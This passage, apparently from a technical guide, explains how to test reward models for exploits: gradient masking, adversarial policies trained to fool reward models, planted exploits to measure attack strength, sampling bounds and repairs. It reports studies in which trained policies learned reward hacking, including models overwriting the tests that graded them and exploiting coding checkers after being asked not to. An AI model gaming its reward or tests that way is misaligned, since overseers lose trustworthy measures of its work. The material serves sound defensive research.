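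Before the first update, the shuffled text scored −18.15 on average, well below the random tokens, and only 9 of 800 answers beat GPT-5. The policy still reached +43.78 because GRPO needs only score differences within each group of eight answers, and every group had them.

The score also depended on the answer's length. In the attack with mismatched vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues cut the finished answers short and scored what was left. The first 1,792 tokens scored about +7, far below GPT-5's score, while the full 2,048 scored above +30. A tester who capped these answers at 1,024 tokens to save computing time would have seen no unusually high scores. A search that builds its text piece by piece and scores every unfinished version would also have had little to guide it.

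The shuffled vocabulary produced higher scores against the Llama-based reward model, while the mismatched vocabularies produced higher scores against the Qwen-based one. In both cases, the higher-scoring attack started from a Llama policy and the other started from a Qwen policy, so it isn't clear whether the scrambling method or the starting policy made the difference.

These results aren't evidence of gradient masking, because Zhang and colleagues didn't try a gradient attack on the same models. Tamber and colleagues' gradient-guided swaps succeeded against reward models from the same family, which suggests that those models' gradients are at least partly useful. The attack does show that exploits exist and that training can find them, but ordinary training might not, because an unscrambled policy gives such gibberish a vanishingly small probability. A developer could reasonably exclude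 gibberish from the set of reachable outputs if they know that the reward model will only ever score fluent answers, but should be slower to do so if the policy will train for a long time with no KL penalty.

### Rewarding the policy for finding mistakes

Plain reinforcement learning may raise the reward just by writing better answers. Bukharin and colleagues instead pay the policy for answers on which the reward model is probably wrong. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$, and trains a policy on

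$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the starting policy gets on the prompt, and $C$ is a constant that keeps the second case below the first. The policy's answer therefore has to score above $T(x)$ on the target model before the policy is rewarded for a low score on the other one. The weight $\lambda$ is large, between 8 and 12, so that the policy can't succeed with answers that both models score highly but by different amounts. Afterwards, Bukharin and colleagues keep only answers on which the disagreement is unusually large.

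The attacks targeted three reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark: a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model built on Llama, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The attacking policy started from a Llama model with only eight billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer to another answer but a judge preferred the other one. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced an answer, judged 50 pairs for each method. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged a larger set.

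| Target | Synonym swaps, human judges | Ordinary training for longer, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each model had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation.

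The column for ordinary training shows that it is an unreliable way to attack a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the target's score for 240 steps, three times the number that gave the best results, and people judged only about a fifth of its attacks successful. Many of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The energy-based study trained for 3,000 steps, so a longer run might have done more damage. But for the same effort, a policy rewarded for finding the target's mistakes is clearly a better attacker.

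The method's success also depends heavily on the details of its design. In a synthetic version of the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judgement. The full method succeeded 93% of the time on the training prompts, by a strict standard that required the answer to fall in the bottom few percent by the reference score. The success rate was 73% without the final filtering, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold.

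The last column of the table shows how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. On Llama-Nemotron, people counted 83% of the attacks as successful and Llama 405B counted 24%. The judge and the target both belong to the Llama family, so they may share some blind spots, although the published results don't test this. A judge can also overcount successes. For synonym swaps against Skywork, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% as successful, people 20% and Llama 405B 2%. A tester who uses a language model as judge should have people check a sample of the attacks it counted as successful and a sample of those it didn't.

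Adv-RM can't find an exploit that works on both reward models. A tester with a fast, trusted reference judgement $J$, such as an automatic check of final answers, could use it in place of $R_2$ and search for outputs with a high reward and a low judgement. A different judgement would need to confirm the results, because the policy would also be rewarded for outputs that $J$ wrongly rates low. Training one attacking policy took about 192 GPU-hours on A100 chips, the same as an ordinary training run in that project.

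Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with synonym swaps, rewriting in another style, answers borrowed from other prompts, and the longer ordinary training. None of these methods uses the reward model's gradient. The results therefore show that the three models have exploits, but not whether a gradient attack would have found them.

### Gradient and reinforcement learning on the same reward

The direct test for masking would be to train two policies on the same reward model, one by following the model's gradient and the other by reinforcement learning, and see which finds exploits. A few studies come close to doing this.

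In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a learned sentiment classifier as the reward. The pathwise version, which used the Gumbel-softmax with straight-through estimation, reached a test reward of 0.763, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. Since the pathwise gradient beat both reinforcement-learning methods, it was evidently not masked, at least on the way to ordinary high scores. Without straight-through estimation, the classifier read soft blends of tokens and the pathwise version reached only 0.590. That is below REINFORCE, so an engineer who had tried only this version might have wrongly attributed the poor result to masking in the reward model.

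Nel also sketches a proof that the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than the score-function gradient when the reward is smooth. The measurements don't support this for the soft version, whose gradient variance was 68.44, compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE and 0.003 for the straight-through version. Nel compares the policies only by reward and doesn't evaluate the text separately, so it's unclear whether the highest-scoring policy wrote the most positive reviews or exploited the classifier's weaknesses.

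Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) collected human judgements of generated images in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 to maximise reward from ImageReward, a model of human preferences. Every method used the same 1.5 million prompts, and training continued until the reward stopped rising. The table omits two methods, ranked second and last by the human judges, that use neither pathwise nor policy-gradient training.

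| Training method | ImageReward (the training reward) | Separate beauty score | Human rank among five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL (pathwise) | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT (pathwise) | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

ReFL reached by far the highest reward, but people preferred the images from reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to over-optimization and show examples of ReFL images with too much detail and fine noise. This is the opposite of gradient masking, because following ImageReward's gradient led directly to exploits.

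DRaFT is the more informative comparison because it ended at almost the same reward as reinforcement learning. However, people ranked its images lower, and their beauty score fell below the untrained generator's. This fits the idea that following the gradient directly leads to more exploits for each point of reward. But some of the reinforcement-learning method's advantage may come from its loss, which included the generator's original training objective to prevent over-optimization. The team that developed the reinforcement-learning method also made the comparison.

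The ReDiF experiments also held the reward fixed, but they have the problems described earlier. No published comparison seems to separate the effect of the gradient from everything else. An experiment that did so would start both kinds of training from the same policy, train the same weights, remove the KL penalty and other safeguards, and tune each method separately. At regular intervals it would record the reward and a held-out reference judgement, then compare the two methods at equal reward instead of equal time.

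If the reference judgement falls in the same way for pathwise training and reinforcement learning, the gradient makes exploitation faster but no worse. If it falls earlier for pathwise training, direct access to the gradient leads to more exploits. If the gradient is masked, pathwise training would stall at a modest reward with no drop in the reference judgement, while reinforcement learning, with the same starting point and the same reachable outputs, would go on to high rewards and bad answers.

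## Testing the attacks when they find nothing

A tester may follow the gradient, run long searches, train several policies and still find no exploit. Each attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with how sound the reward model is. A null result is therefore evidence that the model is sound only if the attack would probably have found an exploit had one existed.

Suppose the tester starts with even odds that the reward model has an exploit within reach, and that the attack finds such exploits with probability $q$. After a null result, the probability that an exploit exists is

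$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

With $q=0.95$ this is about 5%. With $q=0.04$ it is 49%, so the attack has told the tester almost nothing.

The five warning signs don't measure $q$, and Popovic and colleagues showed that a defence can mask its gradients without triggering any of them. A more direct test is to hide a known exploit in the model and see whether the attack finds it.

### Planted exploits in image classifiers

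Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a test for defended classifiers. For each test image, they replaced only the network's final layer, training the new one to distinguish two sets of randomly perturbed copies of the image: one well inside the permitted distance $\epsilon$ and one at exactly that distance. If the new layer separates the sets perfectly, every copy at distance $\epsilon$ is an adversarial example. They then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation, unchanged, on each modified network and scored it by the share of images for which it found an adversarial example.

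Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of at least 95%. The original attack fell short for eleven of the thirteen published defences they examined. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. On the first of these two, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images, because its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and taking 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 100%, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence added a detector that rejects suspicious images. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 26%. An attack on both the network and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

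A weak evaluation can still pass the test. In one case, the attack worked, but the evaluation used it to change the label the classifier predicted rather than the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In another, the test was so easy that random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare each attack's score with that of a random attack that makes about as many queries. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and relaxing it until the attack being tested nearly always succeeds. If the random attack does almost as well at that setting, passing is little evidence that the evaluation is strong.

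Four of the improved attacks broke real defences but failed the test. Success against the real model is sufficient proof that an attack works, so the test score matters only when the attack finds nothing.

### Planting an exploit in a reward model

The tester adds a bonus to a copy of the reward model,

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \alpha\, b(y),$$

where $b(y)$ is 1 if the output contains a chosen pattern and 0 otherwise. The pattern should make an output plainly bad, such as an irrelevant sentence repeated several times. The procedure is then:

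1. Insert the pattern into about a hundred ordinary outputs and raise $\alpha$ until nearly all of them score above $\tau$, the score of a good honest answer. Confirm with the reference judgement that these outputs are bad.
2. Estimate how often the starting policy writes the pattern.
3. Run every attack with the same code, settings, budget, starting policy and number of seeds as on the real reward model.
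4. Record how often each attack finds the pattern and how long it takes.
5. Repeat with other patterns.

Whoever runs the attacks should not know the pattern, because it is very easy to tune an attack towards a known answer.

For gradient attacks, it matters where the bonus goes. If $b$ is 0 or 1, its gradient is zero, and the attack would miss the pattern even if the reward model's own gradients were perfect. If $b$ is smooth, an attack could pass the test and still be useless against real exploits. The gradient of the copy is $\nabla R + \alpha\nabla b$, so the attack could follow the second term to the planted exploit while the first term is completely masked.

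Zimmermann and colleagues' design avoids both problems because the new layer reads the network's own features. For a reward model with last hidden state $h(x,y)$, raw score $w\cdot h$ and scoring code $S$, the equivalent is

$$R'(x,y) = S\big(w\cdot h(x,y) + \alpha\, g(h(x,y))\big),$$

where $g$ is a small readout trained to give a high value when the pattern is present and a low one otherwise. The gradient that leads to the planted exploit now has to pass through the same network, sigmoid and rounding as the gradient that leads to a real one. (In a process reward model, the bonus belongs in the step scores, before the rule that combines them.) Zimmermann and colleagues also rescaled their new layer to match the original range of logits, since very large or small logits can make a weak attack fail.

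The tester should vary how rare the pattern is and whether partial versions of it earn part of the bonus. Suppose the pattern consists of four irrelevant sentences, and the policy includes each of them independently in 2% of its answers. All four then appear together in 0.000016% of answers. Only the full pattern earns the bonus in the "cliff" version, while each sentence earns a quarter of the bonus in the "slope" version.

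| Before any training | Cliff | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 5,000 samples include the full pattern | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Chance that 512,000 samples include the full pattern | 8% | 8% |
| Groups of eight answers in which the bonus differs | 0.0001% | 48% |
| Relative size of the policy gradient for each sentence | 1 | 31,250 |
| Single insertions that raise an ordinary answer's score | None | Any of the four sentences |

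The last two rows show why the two versions test different abilities. When the bonus is the only reward, the gradient that encourages one sentence is proportional to $\alpha p^4(1-p)$ on the cliff and $\tfrac14\alpha p(1-p)$ on the slope, with $p=0.02$. Reinforcement learning and beam search can climb the slope one sentence at a time, but they can find the cliff only by chance. Best-of-n gains nothing from the slope, because its samples don't build on one another. If an attack finds the slope version but misses the cliff, its null result on the real model is evidence only against exploits that can be reached through steps that each raise the reward.

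Results from a single level of difficulty can be very misleading. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word game in a file and made the file harder to find across six levels. Two of the five models tested read the file in every run at the easiest level and in no run at any other level. For reward programs that check code, the patterns can imitate realistic bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives as examples a checker that runs only the visible tests and one that accepts printed text as proof of correctness.

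### Eight planted preferences

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very close to this procedure in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a medical dataset (HealthBench) and an instruction-following one (VerInstruct). A language model with 27 billion parameters scored answers against a written rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained the one pattern planted in that run. The patterns were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself.

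The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the pattern was less common in answers that did the task well. Exploitation begins when the planted bonus is clearly inflating the average reward and the pattern has become common among high-scoring answers.

| Dataset | Planted pattern | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
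| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | – | Never |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | – | Never |

GRPO found six of the eight planted patterns, so $q$ is about 75% for patterns like these. With only eight trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%. The estimate also depends heavily on the length of the run. After 200 steps GRPO had found three of the eight, so a tester who stopped there would have estimated $q$ at about 38%.

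Wang and colleagues suspect that the two missed patterns were too rare in their datasets for the policy to discover in time. They tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 in some runs. The policy discovered patterns earlier with a larger bonus, although patterns with low odds ratios still took longer. The tester should keep $\alpha$ as small as step 1 allows, because an oversized bonus makes the attack look better than it is.

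In a related experiment, reported in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered a program that checks arithmetic answers so that it accepted any answer containing a planted phrase. Initially rare phrases spread during training if they tended to accompany right answers. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers became rarer still and had no effect on training. That is discouraging for anyone using reinforcement learning as a test, because testers most want to find patterns that accompany bad work. At least some of the planted patterns should therefore accompany bad work.

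Showing that an attack is reliable takes many trials. If an attack finds all $m$ planted exploits, the 95% lower confidence bound on $q$ is $0.05^{1/m}$, which is 74% for 10 exploits, 86% for 20 and 95% for 59. The bound applies only to exploits that resemble the planted ones.

### Repairing a gradient attack

When a gradient attack misses a planted exploit, the tester needs to know why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six ways such attacks fail, each with a measurement that detects it. The list was written for classifiers, but testers can apply it to reward models by replacing the classification loss with the reward.

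| What goes wrong | How to detect it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Use a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass |
| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, over 100 tiny random perturbations | Average over the randomness or over perturbations |
| The attack discards its own success | An earlier point succeeds but the final one doesn't | Return the best point |
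| The attack stops too early | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps or change their size |
| The attack targets a different model | It succeeds on the substitute and fails on the target | Include every part of the target |
| The attack gets stuck on flat ground | It fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found a basic mistake in the standard gradient attack of the four most widely used attack libraries. The attack returns only its final input, so it can discard a successful one it found earlier. Someone who trains a policy against a reward model and examines only the final checkpoint makes the same mistake.

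Some of the repairs were trivial. The original evaluation of one defence, an ensemble of networks, used only 10 attack steps and found 48% accuracy. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0%. For defensive distillation, attacking the logits instead of the saturated output reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%. None of the six indicators fired on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, which Pintor and colleagues had attacked properly. They also tested six more recent defences with strong automated attacks. Against each defence, the attack failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on how much it could change them, so the accuracy figures for these defences may also be too high. They caution that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator fires.

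### Why similar scores stall reinforcement learning

As described earlier, reinforcement learning slows down when the policy's samples all score about the same. A short derivation explains why. For one prompt, let $V(\theta)$ be the expected reward under the policy $\pi_\theta$. The score-function formula gives

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-V)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big],$$

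where the second step works because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|\nabla V\| \;\le\; \mathrm{SD}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|^2},$$

where $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own samples.

For a language model, the second factor can't grow without limit to make up for a small first one. The policy draws each token from a softmax, and the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has length at most $\sqrt2$. If an answer has $L$ tokens and a small change in the parameters moves the logits by at most $\gamma$ times as much, then

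$$\|\nabla V\| \;\le\; \sqrt2\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}(r).$$

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound, $6L\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3}$, for rewards between −1 and 1, and extends it to PPO. This bound is looser in that range, but it also implies that the gradient shrinks as the spread of the scores shrinks, even if much higher rewards exist elsewhere.

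The bound doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. In their 2025 paper on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues tested this by building a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but kept the scores close together. Its reward variance was 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.314 to 0.630, but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The policy improved more slowly when trained against the perfectly accurate model than against less accurate ones. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one pass through the data.

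If a tester plants an exploit that has probability $p$ and scores $\alpha$ more than every other answer, and the other answers all score the same, then $\mathrm{SD}(r)=\alpha\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When the exploit appears in one answer in a million and $\alpha=1$, the standard deviation is only 0.001. The problem is worse in GRPO, because a group of answers that all get the same reward contributes no gradient (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*). With the same exploit and groups of eight, 99.999% of groups would contribute nothing.

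The tester should therefore log the standard deviation of the raw reward scores for each prompt. Where it is close to zero, a reinforcement-learning run in which the reward doesn't rise is not evidence of resistance. Best-of-n is a sensible alternative on those prompts, although it can only find an exploit if one is sampled.

Adjusting the usual settings probably won't solve the problem. In the 2023 experiments, Razin and colleagues found that higher learning rates, different sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied outputs were all inadequate. A short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning worked much better. On some datasets, supervised training on as few as 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. An attacker can likewise first train the policy on a few examples of suspected exploits,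 so that it produces similar outputs often enough to learn from them.

### Policies that don't look for exploits

Some policies rarely try the outputs that would reveal an exploit, even if they can write them. The research group EleutherAI encountered this while building a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Programs that checked the code determined the rewards, so there was no reward gradient to mask. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

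Even the slow rise in the team's example run overstates how much the models learned to exploit the flawed checker. The team measured exploitation as the gap between that checker's reward and a secure checker's. The gap also grows when a genuine but buggy solution passes weak tests, and this accounted for many of the apparent exploits.

Models also seem to miss exploits that they are able to find. The team fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to look, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen fell below 5%. A tester who used only Qwen with an ordinary prompt would have thought these checkers much safer than they were.

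The problem isn't specific to Qwen. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which the policy could overwrite the tests that graded it. Only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. After training on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the exploit, two of six models began to use it within 100 steps, and both were Qwen models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about the weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so during training. Knowing about a weakness therefore seems to matter more than having permission to exploit it, though these experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

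A test should use attacking policies from more than one model family, and the prompt for at least one of them should ask it to find flaws in the reward model. An exploit found this way is still real, but it does not show that an ordinary policy would reach the same exploit in normal training. The tester can check that separately by measuring how often the ordinary policy writes the exploit.

### What N clean samples establish

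A null result from plain sampling at least has an exact interpretation. If the policy writes an exploit with probability $p$, then $N$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If the exploit rate $p$ were above $3/N$, a search of $N$ samples would find at least one exploit at least 95% of the time. Finding none in 5,000 samples therefore bounds the exploit rate at about 0.06%, with 95% confidence.

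The calculation assumes that the reference judgement catches every exploit. If it catches only a share $s$, the bound becomes $3/(sN)$, or 0.12% when it catches half. Planting known exploits in the batch can provide an estimate of $s$. The samples also have to come from many different prompts, because fifty from each of 100 prompts are not 5,000 independent draws.

Above all, the bound applies only to the policy that produced the samples, and training changes the policy. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the exploit's probability before and after training. The KL divergence between the two policies must be at least

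$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0},$$

and a policy that changes only the balance between exploits and everything else needs no more than this. For an exploit right at the bound, with $p_0=0.0006$, reaching half of all outputs takes a divergence of only 3.0. In a 300-token answer, that is 0.01 per token. A policy can thus stay very close to the one that passed the test and still write an exploit every other time.

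A lower starting rate doesn't guarantee a better outcome either. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that wrongly accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number with one that accepted such errors on one side only. The second checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it ended worse. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can begin exploiting its reward at very different times, depending on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of samples per prompt.

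The scorer's error rate can also change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, but a policy that improves during training could have the same effect.

A tester who wants a bound for a later policy has to draw new samples from it. Covering 20 checkpoints with 95% confidence overall raises the 3 in the formula to about 6, so 5,000 clean samples from each would bound the rate at 0.12% for all 20. The policies between checkpoints remain untested, and a policy can collapse within a few steps.

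## Deciding what the results show and what to repair

Most sets of results fit one of the patterns below. More than one can apply, since a reward model with masked gradients may also be connected to a broken sampling chain. It is best to rule out a broken chain first, because a pathwise run doesn't test the reward model until the chain works.

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | Evidence required | Next test |
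|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks fail, but search or reinforcement learning finds exploits | Masked gradients | The gradient attack could have reached the same outputs, and its gradient leads it no better than chance | Smooth or replace the faulty stage, then repeat the gradient attack |
| Pathwise training stays flat, but gradient ascent directly on the outputs raises the score | Broken generator chain | The gradient disappears between the output and the weights, and a simple reward such as brightness also stays flat | Repair the chain and train again |
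| The attack used for hardening now fails, but a different kind succeeds | Robustness to one attack only | The successful attack makes changes that the failed one can't, and the gradient still beats random choices | Retrain on both kinds and test with a third |
| Every attack fails, and the attacks also miss rare planted exploits | Exploits may be too rare for the tests | Detection rates for planted exploits of several frequencies | Draw more samples, or start from a policy trained on suspected exploits |
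| Every attack fails, and the attacks find nearly all planted exploits | Resistance within a stated budget | Working gradients, enough planted exploits, and a budget at least as large as the planned use | Repeat when the policy, optimizer or budget changes |

The last two patterns look identical until someone plants exploits.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's reward model scores product photographs from 0 to 10, with human raters as the reference judgement. A good honest photograph scores about 8. Pathwise training of an image generator raises the average score only from 6.1 to 6.2 in 2,000 steps, and the raters see nothing wrong with the images.

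The engineers replace the reward with average brightness, and the same training quickly raises brightness from 0.45 to 0.93, so the sampling chain works. They then attack the reward model on 200 prompts reserved for this test. A prompt counts as exploited if an attack produces an image that scores above 8 but that raters consider bad. The gradient attacks and the search start from a poor image and may change each pixel by at most 8/255.

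| Attack | Original model | Retrained on search exploits | Retrained on exploits from all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged over small random changes | 96 | 71 | 0 |
| Random-patch search, 10,000 queries per prompt | 55 | 4 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, five runs of 1,000 steps | 140 | 133 | 0 |

On the original model, the search found exploits on 55 prompts, while following the plain gradient found them on only 2, although both methods could make the same changes. Following an averaged gradient found exploits on 96 prompts. The gradients are therefore masked, probably by a fine ripple in the score.

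Retraining on the search exploits alone almost stops the search but barely affects reinforcement learning, so the model has become robust to one attack. Retraining on exploits from every attack brings all the counts to zero. (That is optimistic. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, every editing attack still succeeded more than half the time after their combined training.)

To find out what the zeros mean, the engineers plant 20 exploits that the generator produces at least once in 10,000 images, and the attacks find all of them. The attacks find only 3 of 10 planted exploits that appear about once in a million images. The engineers also draw 10,000 images, each for a different prompt. Raters check every image that scores above 8 and find no exploits, though they catch 90% of the planted ones mixed into the batch. The results justify this claim:

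> On 200 product-photograph prompts, no attack found an image that scores above 8 but that raters consider bad. The attacks used plain gradients, averaged gradients, searches of 10,000 queries per prompt, and five reinforcement-learning runs of 1,000 steps each. These attacks would exploit at most 1.5% of such prompts, and they find at least 86% of exploits like the 20 more common planted ones. The untrained generator produces exploits in at most 0.033% of images. Each of these three bounds has 95% confidence on its own. The claim does not cover longer runs, other generators, or exploits that appear less than once in 10,000 images.

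The claim is specific enough to guide decisions. If the company uses the untrained generator for best-of-16, at most about 0.5% of prompts will have an exploit among their 16 images. However, a reinforcement-learning run that draws 512,000 images could sample about 170 exploits even before training makes them more common. The sampling bound alone would not justify such a run, so the claim must also rest on the reinforcement-learning attacks.

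### Does masking protect a reward model in practice?

Leaving a masked reward model alone may be reasonable, because the developer chooses how to optimize against it, whereas a classifier's attacker chooses the attack. If the developer will only ever use pathwise training on one generator, exploits that this training can't reach do no harm there. A saturating score may even help, because the gradient fades as outputs reach high scores and training stops pushing them further.

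But developers rarely use a reward model in only one way. Bukharin and colleagues list data selection, reinforcement learning and moderation of a deployed model's outputs among the usual purposes, and *GARDO* describes both policy-gradient methods and direct backpropagation as standard ways to train image generators on a reward. In robotics, *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) finds that planners exploit a reward learned from human preferences when they sample possible actions and use the reward to choose among them.

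Even simple filtering, which uses no gradient, can expose an exploit. Suppose an exploit appears once in 10,000 outputs and scores higher than everything else. If a developer keeps the top-scoring 1% of outputs as training data, the exploit's share rises from 0.01% to 1%.

A small engineering change can also remove the protection. For example, switching a saturated sigmoid from bfloat16 to 32 bits may stop its slope from rounding to zero, and Adam may then rescale the gradient to a useful size. A new sampler, or averaging over small random changes, can undo other kinds of masking. The protection may fail against a more capable generator too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) cites earlier examples in which stronger policies exploited a flawed reward that weaker ones did not.

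Masking also hides real improvements. In the invented example, pathwise training raised the score by only 0.1, so the developer avoided the exploits but gained almost nothing. Masking is useful as protection only if it hides exploits but not better outputs. That can happen by accident, for instance when only one term of a combined reward lacks a gradient, but masking is not generally more likely to hide bad outputs than good ones.

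Masking can therefore protect one pipeline as long as nobody changes it. A developer who relies on this should record that the reward model may be used only in that unchanged pipeline, and should not describe the model as robust.

### Repairs that change the scores

Restoring the gradient doesn't remove the exploits and may make them easier to reach. It is still worth doing during testing, because the developer can use the gradient to find exploits and then remove them.

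| Repair | What it changes | Effect on exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on exploits | The reward model's scores | Removes those that resemble the training examples |
| Editing the reward head | The reward model's scores | Removes those that depend on the deleted features |
| Ensembles | The combined score | Weakens those that the members don't share |
| KL limits | How far the policy moves | Leaves them in the reward model |
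| Penalizing the policy's gradient | Which high-reward policies training favours | Leaves them in the reward model |

Bukharin and colleagues turned each exploit their attacking policy found into a preference pair. The exploit was the rejected answer, and an above-average answer from the starting policy was the preferred one. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their own attack no longer worked.

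Ordinary policy training provides better evidence because it is a different attack. With a retrained reward model, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one. Training was also more stable than with either of two ensembles, one using the average score and the other subtracting a penalty for disagreement. However, in a synthetic test the best policy was only slightly better than without the repair, so the main benefit was slower exploitation. Adding many more than 1,000 exploits made the policies worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

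Tamber and colleagues trained Llama policies with eight billion parameters, using either an ordinary reward model or one that had undergone the combined adversarial training described earlier. A language model then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Strength of the reward model's adversarial training | KL penalty | Wins against the ordinary reward model's policy | Ties | Losses |
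|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

The advantage is statistically significant but small, at about 4 to 7 percentage points. The policies trained on the hardened reward models also had a lower KL divergence per token from the starting policy, and the high-strength models produced the lowest. Since these policies also won more comparisons, the lower divergence probably means that less of their change from the starting policy went into exploits, rather than that they had learned less.

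The two studies suggest that retraining helps even when an intensive search can still fool the reward model. In Tamber and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, language-model swaps still fooled it. Policy training seems to miss some exploits that an intensive search finds.

*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model without retraining it. The method compares good answers with matched exploits to find directions in the model's hidden state that are associated with reward hacking. It then removes those directions from the reward head, the vector $w$ that turns the hidden state into a score:

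$$w' = w - UU^{\top}w,$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. Moving the hidden state along one of them no longer changes the score, so the gradient there is correctly zero. This makes the edit less likely to cause masking than training against a weak attack. It improved robustness in tests with eight reward models, on a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit. A fixed set of pairs can't show whether a new search would find other directions, though.

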